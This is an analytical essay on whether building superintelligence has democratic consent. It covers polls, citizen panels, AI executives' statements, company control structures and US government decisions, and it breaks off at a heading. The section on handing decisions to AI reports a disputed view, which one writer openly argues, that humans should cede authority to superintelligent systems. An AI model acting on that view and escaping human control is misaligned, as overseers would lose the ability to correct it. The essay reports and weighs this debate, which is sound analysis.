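The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* made scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" the conditions for lifting its proposed ban. The institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, did not specify how large a majority would count as strong, in which countries, or who would measure it.

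The institute's own poll shows how much depends on those details. The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, after giving them descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), emphasises that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30% said never, which leaves about 34% who would accept it once it was proven safe and controllable. Another 16% accepted development under current conditions, and 16% were ambivalent.

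If scientists reached a consensus that convinced everyone who had asked for proof, support would rise to about 50% (16% + 34%). If everyone who was ambivalent also became supportive, it would reach 66%. So even complete success on safety might leave a third of Americans opposed. Two people who signed the statement could then disagree about whether to lift the ban, because one thinks buy-in requires half the public and the other thinks it requires three-quarters.

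The institute describes the 5% who want development "as quickly as possible" as the only supporters of the status quo, which leaves out the respondents who were content with normal business processes. The institute also says the preference for strong oversight signals "a clear mandate", but a survey respondent can't hold anyone to account or change the decision later.

Bryson Gillette's survey also asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with companies fourth. Among people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored badly. But 52% of people who work on AI supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of daily users. These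 results give conflicting evidence on whether the public would consent if it were better informed, as a company might claim.

### How much the wording matters

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports several forced choices between policies:

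- Asked to choose between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation.
- Asked to choose between the same ban and mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.
- Asked to choose between the standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% chose no regulation.

The institute concludes that many people who choose a ban are rejecting an unregulated industry. That seems right, and it means that campaigners for a ban could win a referendum by leaving out the middle option. The result also counts against the Statement on Superintelligence, since the prohibition it calls for may also lack strong public buy-in.

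Estimates of how many people fear extinction vary even more. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covers a Yahoo and YouGov poll from October 2025. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a survey by the magazine The Argument, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. The table compares these three polls with the Politico and Quinnipiac polls.

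| Pollster and date | People asked | What they were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | Americans | Whether "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 63% at least a moderate risk |
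| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | About 1,200 adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Ipsos, October 2026 | Americans | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |

Opinion may have shifted during the year, but most of the variation probably comes from differences in the questions. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone can truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned and tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely.

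Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads to them. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree with single statements, at least 82% agreed with each one, including that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Bryson Gillette asked respondents to rate several approaches separately. Among AI workers, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported "heavily regulated" development, so some must have supported both.

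Survey results differ even on whether American voters view AI favourably. In early March 2026, an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters found that 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively (The Washington Times, 2026). *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports almost the reverse from a July HarrisX survey of 2,011 registered voters, with 56% favourable and 36% unfavourable. Part of the difference may be that more than a quarter of voters in the NBC survey held neither view, compared with only 8% in the HarrisX survey.

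Respondents can't say much about a world they haven't imagined. Jain's colleague Jerusalem Demsas points out that support for a basic income means little until people know whether it would pay $15,000 or $50,000 a year. Superintelligence is much harder to picture than a basic income. A Minnesota truck driver in the Los Angeles Times article mentioned *Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In Bryson Gillette's survey, 67% expected superhuman AI to arrive, although 64% opposed developing it under current conditions. Such resignation could easily be mistaken for consent.

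### AI as a voting issue

In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't consider AI a top issue. They may not have meant their answer, or they may think voting can't prevent extinction. Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion could then change very fast, as it did after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

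By the autumn, AI had become a larger issue in the congressional campaign. Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac that they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails, according to WSHU. But respondents didn't have to choose between that candidate and one they preferred on taxes or abortion. The Associated Press and NORC found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, even though 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on it.

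Politicians could learn little from the elections of 3 November 2026 about what voters wanted done with superintelligence. Data centres had become a prominent issue in major races, but people choosing a senator also consider prices, immigration and the president. Voters who wanted AI to slow down also had no obvious party to choose.

### Rich and developing countries

People in developing countries tend to be more hopeful about AI. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* summarises a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. GZERO Media attributes the optimism to hopes of economic growth and wider opportunity, and the pessimism partly to fears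 for office and entry-level jobs.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found a similar gap in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Across all the countries, 70% thought AI needed regulation, so people can be hopeful about AI without wanting to leave it to the companies.

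Wealth explains only part of the difference. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% of South Koreans were. About half of Brazilians were mainly concerned too, although Public First found Brazilians among the most hopeful. Perhaps many Brazilians expect AI to bring large benefits and still worry about it. Online surveys in countries such as Nigeria and India also reach mainly educated people in cities, who may have the most to gain from AI.

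None of this shows that the developing world accepts the risk of building superintelligence. A Nigerian who expects AI to improve her local clinic hasn't agreed to a 4% chance of catastrophe. Politico asked about a pause only in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 45% and 51% in each country favoured one, and that on average 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that in several of the six, most people would accept their country falling behind if that made AI development safer. These answers make it hard for a government to defend racing as the will of its people.

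The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs the Global Dialogues to hear from more of the world. In each round, about 1,000 people from some 70 countries answer questions online, write their own views and vote on one another's. In the 2025 rounds, participants were more likely to trust their AI chatbot than their elected representatives, though they trusted the companies behind the chatbots much less. If these views are typical, people might see a superintelligence as more legitimate than a parliament, whether or not it had a right to rule.

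### What citizen panels have decided

The best-known citizen panel on AI is the group of about 1,000 Americans that Anthropic convened with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. Using Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers chose the subject, wrote the opening statements, removed unsuitable submissions and turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a set of written principles of the kind Anthropic uses in training. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution.

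Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. Anthropic could overrule the participants at any stage, and it kept its own constitution for the product, though it added a principle from the exercise about respect for disability rights when it released Claude 3 in 2024. Its staff wrote the much longer constitution of January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

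In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each, through its "democratic inputs to AI" programme, to test ways for the public to help set rules for AI behaviour. OpenAI suggested the questions and said from the start that the results wouldn't bind it. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge chatbot answers, and compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It revised the document in places but rejected some popular changes, including one that would have allowed political material tailored to individuals. It published its reasons, so outsiders could see where it had overruled participants.

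In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum in which about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing materials, discussed them in small groups and questioned experts. Meta wanted to know how participants thought chatbots should behave, for example whether they should remember earlier conversations. Most participants accepted chatbots remembering conversations if users knew about it. A forum on AI agents followed in 2024, with participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta said the results would inform its work but did not promise to adopt them.

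Taiwan's government held the panel with the clearest results. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and about 450 of the people who volunteered discussed online scams that used AI-generated images of celebrities. The participants wanted platforms to verify advertisers and share liability for losses, and in July the legislature passed a law imposing similar duties. The ministry chose the question and legislators could have rejected the participants' proposals, but Taiwanese voters can remove those legislators. Nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta has equivalent power over those companies' executives. This comparison is slightly generous to Taiwan because its panel discussed scam advertisements, which hardly anyone defends.

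### The Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2025), by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, sets out the Democracy Levels framework, which rates such exercises by how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. At level 0 the organisation decides alone. At level 1 it consults the public but still makes the decision itself. Higher levels give the public increasingly binding power over the result and more control over which questions come up. At level 5 a democratic system runs the whole decision. The framework assesses the quality of the process separately, including how representative and well informed the participants are, so a well-run panel can still be at level 1.

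The exercises by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are all at level 1. Taiwan's panel was also formally advisory, although it influenced a binding law. Each level applies to a single decision, so a company could be near the top of the scale on how its chatbot talks about religion, by letting the public decide, and at level 0 on whether to train a more powerful model. The company in the running case is at level 0 on every important decision.

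### Asking whether to build it

Obsolete complained that Anthropic's panel could adjust the system but not decide whether to build it, and the same complaint applies to the other panels described here. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that the public has had "virtually no input" into the AI revolution.

The companies can fairly reply that if one of them let a panel stop its research, its rivals would carry on, and that a thousand Americans have no more right than a company to decide for the world. A national legislature, or several governments together, would be a better audience for a panel on whether to build superintelligence. But that doesn't explain why a company shouldn't ask its own participants under what conditions it should stop, and publish the answer.

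People polled on whether to build superintelligence had only a few minutes to decide, while citizen panels had more time but did not consider that question. University of Maryland researchers have used a method between the two, in which a large sample considers arguments for and against a proposal before answering. They used it to survey Americans about a treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons and create an international agency to enforce the ban. After weighing the arguments, 74% were in favour, down from 81% in 2024, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats. Researchers could use a similar survey to study support for a halt to superintelligence, and include the deaths that a delay might cause among the arguments against it.

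## What the leaders of AI companies say about their own authority

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and several of those leaders say the public shouldn't have to trust them, because someone else should make the decisions about advanced AI. These statements don't reliably predict what the leaders will do, since chief executives who give interviews are also talking to regulators, customers and investors. But they do show what the leaders feel they need to justify, and anyone can compare them with the documents that determine who controls each company.

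### Early promises

In October 2016 the New Yorker published a profile of Sam Altman, who had co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory the year before. Altman told the writer, Tad Friend, that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board". He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. Such a board would have had something close to a democratic mandate, but OpenAI never held the elections. The closest it came was to run non-binding experiments in public input.

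OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 said the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power, and to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did and help it instead. A fiduciary must put someone else's interests ahead of his own, as a trustee does for a child who has inherited money. The child doesn't choose the trustee or approve his decisions, so a company can claim to be humanity's fiduciary without consulting humanity. But unlike the child's relatives, who can take a bad trustee to court, humanity can't sue OpenAI under the Charter. OpenAI also judges for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to deserve its help.

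In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared". Three months later he and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, though they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. They did not propose a vote on whether to build superintelligence, because they thought stopping it would take something like a worldwide surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Altman had imagined the public choosing the people in charge in 2016, but by 2023 he was offering it a say over how the systems behave.

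### "No one"

On CBS's *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper told Anthropic's Dario Amodei that nobody had voted for such a massive change to society. Amodei agreed, and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions. When Cooper asked who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

This interview aired on 16 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported it the next day, and a copy of the article's original wording in Briefly's *'I'm deeply uncomfortable': Anthropic CEO warns that a cadre of AI leaders* says it "aired on Sunday". The companion article, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, gives Anthropic's value as $183 billion, about a tenth of what the press expected a year later. Townhall treats the interview as an event of November 2026 and quotes a social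 media post from the end of that month that presents the clip as news. Anthropic sold shares to the public that month under rules that gave its founders a majority of shareholder votes, but Amodei gave his answer a year earlier, so he was not commenting on those rules.

In the same programme, Cooper called AI an experiment. Amodei accepted the word and said Anthropic was trying to put "bumpers or guardrails" on it, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*. He said that companies that kept quiet about the dangers could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies. Under the Nuremberg Code, though, warning the subjects of an experiment is not enough, because they must also consent to it.

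Amodei went further in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. After discussing authoritarian governments, he wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. He pointed out that the companies control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users every day.

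Altman has been more willing to claim responsibility. In September 2025 he said that OpenAI had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers about how ChatGPT should behave, but had to make the decisions itself. He said, "The person I think you should hold accountable for those calls is me," according to Quartz's *Sam Altman hasn't had ’a good night of sleep’ since ChatGPT launched*. Accountability normally means that someone can impose a penalty. Users can leave ChatGPT and courts can enforce the law, but only OpenAI's board can dismiss Altman.

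On 4 October 2026 Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and of "people having the agency". He was explaining how OpenAI differs from people who want a single San Francisco laboratory to hold the technology, prevent all harm and hand out the benefits. He called that "a completely unacceptable trade-off", according to Reuters' *AI benefits warrant accepting some risks, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Says AI’s Benefits Are Worth ‘Bad Things Happening’* (2026) adds that he did not accept "really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control to AI. One of the critics in Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane': Sam Altman Sparks Horror* (2026) complained that he hadn't specified which bad things he meant.

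In context, Altman was rejecting something very like the company in the running case. His reason is good, since a laboratory that prevented every hack and scam would have to supervise what everyone did with AI. But the agency he describes is that of users, who can decide what to ask a model but have no say in what OpenAI trains next or how much danger is worth accepting. The person whose hospital goes offline in a cyberattack may also not be the one who benefits. Altman may be right that people have good reason to accept this arrangement, but that is only hypothetical consent.

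### Proposals to share control

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei urged the industry to slow down and wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with him almost at once. In an interview broadcast the next day (CBS News, *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 13, 2026*), Amodei proposed that several companies admit outside evaluators, then agree on safety standards and perhaps on the pace of releases, with the government taking part. In the longer term, he said, the United States and China might agree on a speed limit for AI progress, though he wasn't sure this was possible.

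Amodei also said in the interview that it had always been "very strange" that a private company was building this technology. The reporter, Jo Ling Kent, asked whether he would give it up to the government. He said he would give it up to the right combination of governments, because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. When she asked whether he would hand over Anthropic itself, he said he didn't know about handing it over, but that elected governments might exercise "some kind of joint governance", which would be "the work of years". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested an international research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, with inspectors and a body like the UN above it.

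Either arrangement would be very different from the present one. Obsolete notes that Amodei thinks AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2027, so governance that takes years to build might begin only after the most important decisions have been made. He told a podcast in February 2026 that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but not yet, because legislatures are so slow. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

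The comparison is fair, but the companies set much of the pace that legislatures can't match. If slowness were the only obstacle, the natural remedy would be to slow development until the institutions could act. Amodei's September essay moves in that direction. However, thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for the share sale, concludes that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run shows some willingness to act alone, though a general slowdown would be a much larger sacrifice.

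Some employees have been less patient than their chief executives. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They asked the companies to let staff raise concerns publicly without retaliation. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly, and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa, writing in the Indian Express, reply that the public shouldn't have to depend on employees speaking out. Resignations can alert people to possible problems but don't give them a way to fix those problems.

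### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

On 25 November 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that rival executives were objecting to a view common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the report described a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that humans will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this and said Amodei has consistently supported human oversight.

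The report is modest evidence, because Anthropic's competitors gain if the public believes it and because it combines predicting a handover with recommending one. OpenAI's Dean Ball separated the two when he told Axios that the idea was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but that people who hold it don't always think a handover would be good. Obsolete also cites an Anthropic slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is several years old and may have been a joke, so it is weak evidence of what the company intends now. Still, some people do favor a handover, including Bentham's Bulldog, who has openly argued for one to morally reflective AIs.

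Amodei denied it the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always claimed it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if this were true, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and that the same argument applies to government by AI.

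Taken literally, this puts consent ahead of outcomes more firmly than most of the philosophers do. It would forbid the company in the running case from stopping its rivals even if the alternative were a 30% chance of extinction. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for existing. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 describes the company as betting that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier. This justifies the company on grounds of security, and nobody outside it voted on the bet. Amodei could reply that making a product is different from governing people. That reply is convincing for a chatbot, but less so for a technology that he thinks could end in catastrophe.

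Amodei also distinguished governing the world from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He thought no single decision-maker should settle which tasks to automate, and accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling similar products. The distinction is least clear in AI research, where the task is to shape the next system. Amodei repeated Anthropic's view that it would not be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. But thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. The two positions are consistent if people do supervise the work, but Anthropic decides how much supervision is enough.

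Rival executives have made the same commitment to human control in vaguer terms. Altman said in November, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and urged the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang did not offer to slow down Meta or ask the government to stop it. Wang could not have committed Meta to much, because Mark Zuckerberg controls the company.

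### What Anthropic tells Claude about legitimate power

Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains the fullest account of legitimacy that any of these companies uses in training. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, and AI could replace them. The constitution therefore asks Claude to refuse to help with a seizure of power, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, it asks Claude to consider whether people gained the power through a process widely recognised as fair, whether others can check it and later undo it, and whether it is used openly.

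The company in the running case fails the tests of process and accountability, and probably the test of openness. So if its system were a model trained successfully on this document, it ought to refuse to shut down the rivals. This is a real safeguard against misuse by Anthropic's staff, but they can rewrite the document, so it depends on their restraint.

The constitution also bears on the dispute about a handover. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. But it says that giving AIs irrevocable, high-stakes power would need "extreme caution", and that it wants to avoid making such decisions now wherever possible. This is consistent with Amodei's denial as far as the present goes, but it leaves open a later handover. The constitution doesn't establish who would be entitled to make that decision.

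### Who can overrule the chief executives

In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's board could fire him, and that this was important. In November the board did fire him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, he returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. Automation would weaken this kind of dependence on human cooperation.

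OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and its non-profit foundation now appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The table compares OpenAI with the other leading American developers.

| Developer | Who can dismiss or overrule its head | Who chooses those people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which includes Altman | The OpenAI Foundation, whose directors choose their own successors |
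| Anthropic | The company's board | A trust elects most directors, and its trustees choose their own successors |
| Google DeepMind | The chief executive and board of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Alphabet's shareholders, though Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes |
| Meta | In law, the company's board | Zuckerberg, who holds about 60% of the votes |
| xAI | The board of SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in 2026 | Musk, who holds most of SpaceX's votes |

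Hassabis is the only one of the five who clearly has a boss, and DeepMind's founders spent years trying unsuccessfully to get more independence from Google. Zuckerberg and Musk can replace directors who oppose them. Altman and Amodei answer to boards that they don't control alone. None of the people in the right-hand column answers to voters for what these companies do.

The share sale of November 2026 changed Anthropic's position in the table. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, five people with no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. In June, before the prospectus was public, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* contrasted this arrangement with the extra votes that founders of most technology companies keep for themselves. Anthropic's founders turned out to have extra votes too. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven co-founders jointly hold a single special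 share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. Financial Express reports that each also has about 1.6% of the total votes through ordinary shares, so together they have roughly 61% of the votes while owning about 22% of the ordinary shares.

Founder control of Anthropic ends only if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition then begins, after which the special share is cancelled. The trust still elects most of the board, but thezvi finds that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees get their special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

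This arrangement mostly takes power from investors, and the public had none to lose. Investors might have pressed for faster growth and less caution, and they would be a poor substitute for the public because share ownership is so unequal. A person who trusts the founders' judgment can reasonably prefer the founders to investors. But the arrangement also lets insiders, acting together, defeat the one body that Anthropic designed to be independent of them. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's discomfort about a few people making these decisions.

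### Whether markets and law supply enough authority

In response to Cooper's question, Townhall argues that nobody elected Amodei and Altman and nobody should have. It says a vote can provide legitimacy without competence, and an economy needs competence. In its account, the market rewards useful risks and punishes bad ones, while the government regulates the effects. It holds that voters should decide who holds power and how far that power reaches, but not which inventions are likely to succeed.

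The legal half of this argument is stronger than it first appears. Claude's constitution similarly says that Anthropic's right to oversee Claude comes from current laws and norms, not from any special wisdom. Voters elect the people who make those laws. Reuters reports that President Trump has repeatedly said that existing law enforcement is enough and that AI needs no new rules, so an elected president knowingly left these decisions to the companies. That choice was democratic, at least for Americans, even if critics dislike it.

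AI companies' legal right to train models is weaker than a mandate. A central bank governor has only the powers that the law gives her, while the companies may do whatever the law hasn't forbidden. Their right to train models therefore doesn't show that legislators considered the risk and accepted it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also doubted that ordinary corporate governance, which protects shareholders and prevents fraud, was adequate for AI companies.

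Market discipline fails in the cases that matter most. No market would remain to punish anyone after an extinction, and shareholders would not bear the full losses from a smaller catastrophe. Anthropic warns in its filing that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, International Business Times reports. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion plans a training run with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but shareholders can lose at most the value of the company, so their expected loss is only $20 billion. They would expect to profit if the run earned them $50 billion, even if its total benefit to the world was far less than the expected damage.

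Townhall's own principle also supports the opposite conclusion. If democracy belongs in deciding who holds power and how far it reaches, it applies to a company once the company has power over people who aren't its customers. Amodei says that AI companies are approaching that position. One example is Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models in autonomous weapons, which Amodei says he upheld in the face of legal sanctions. A supplier may ordinarily refuse a sale, and many people will be glad that Anthropic did. But as governments come to depend on a few AI systems, refusing becomes a way to overrule elected officials. Sharma and Monalisa describe the same change from the government's side, where states keep their formal authority but exercise it through systems that private companies build and the public can't inspect.

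### Candour or cover

The disclaimers can be read as sincere and useful. Amodei did not have to say that nobody elected him, and saying so helps anyone who wants to regulate his company. Anthropic has backed laws that would restrict it, and OpenAI has joined it in supporting stricter state laws, according to PYMNTS. Leaders of most powerful industries have claimed that they could be trusted. A chief executive who says he can't be makes it easier for legislators to act, and on this reading he is not at fault if they don't.

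On the opposite reading, the disclaimers help the companies carry on. Quartz calls Amodei's January essay a positioning statement by a billionaire who begs society to restrain a race he is helping to lead. Obsolete argues that Amodei has already decided, for everyone else, to build the technology. Admitting the lack of a mandate can also disarm criticism, because it is awkward to accuse someone of something he has just admitted.

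Both readings can be partly true of Amodei, and neither requires guessing at his motives. A leader's disclaimer of authority is worth more if it comes with a body that could overrule him, a date by which that body will exist, and something he gives up until then. By that measure, Amodei's support for outside evaluators has some value, although they can observe and report but cannot stop him. His idea of joint governance named no body or date. The signed White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. In the share sale, where he and his co-founders had the most freedom to choose who could overrule them, they increased their own control.

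PYMNTS also warns that a slowdown could increase the leading companies' authority if they help decide which capabilities are dangerous and how fast rivals may advance. It suggests asking who selects the evaluators, who pays them and who gains when development slows. Having a regulator appoint the evaluators and paying them from public funds would address much of that worry, and a company that sincerely wanted someone else to decide would have little reason to object.

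## How governments have taken decisions on frontier AI since 2025

Since 2025 the American president and his officials have made most of the important federal decisions about frontier AI, while other governments have relied more on legislatures or published rules. Congress has never created a regulator to appoint the evaluators who test AI models. The size of the mandate gap in each case depends on who made the decision and under what law, whether a legislature voted, and whether the public could read the terms and a court could review them.

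### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads or founders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its main commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside evaluator to check it again, and give the reports to an independent committee of its board. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

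Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House released the text, but no legislature voted on it, and a company that dismissed its outside evaluator would not break any law.

Companies don't need a democratic mandate to promise to test their own products, so on its face the accord leaves only a small gap. But Austin points out that it also looks like an informal antitrust exemption, because it has the companies meet regularly to set standards, and they had called antitrust law the main obstacle to working together on safety. Congress would normally decide who gets such an exemption. The administration can also withdraw its approval whenever it likes. Weeks before the signing, Trump had threatened to use criminal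 and regulatory power against companies that tried to slow AI down. The morning after it, Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are building a joint standards body, modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin notes that the brokers' organisation answers to a federal regulator, while the new body will answer only to the companies that fund it.

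Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force has 120 days to write a report, and its charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches to the government. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out that nothing released so far gives the force a role in enforcing the accord. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that Congress has not authorised it.

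Presidents don't need that authorisation to ask for advice, but several of the advisers hold real power in their other jobs. Ferguson can investigate the companies. The Cato Institute reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of the vice chairs, has said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". The Justice Department has its own task force, which will recommend enforcement priorities and develop guidance on prosecutions. It wrote the founding memorandum on 13 October and announced it on 5 November, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

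### The unpublished framework

The US government's review of new models is based on an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies must develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

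The order says that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or create any right enforceable in court. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have required licences without an existing or new statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order didn't define a covered model or provide new money for the work.

Officials finished the detailed framework by early August and have refused to publish it. Neither they nor the participating companies have to release the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The AI Now Institute says that only those companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, will see the details. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent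 advantage* that this gives them an advantage over smaller rivals, because a developer can't prepare for rules it hasn't read. One of the few known provisions is that nothing in the framework restricts open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### Export controls on Anthropic

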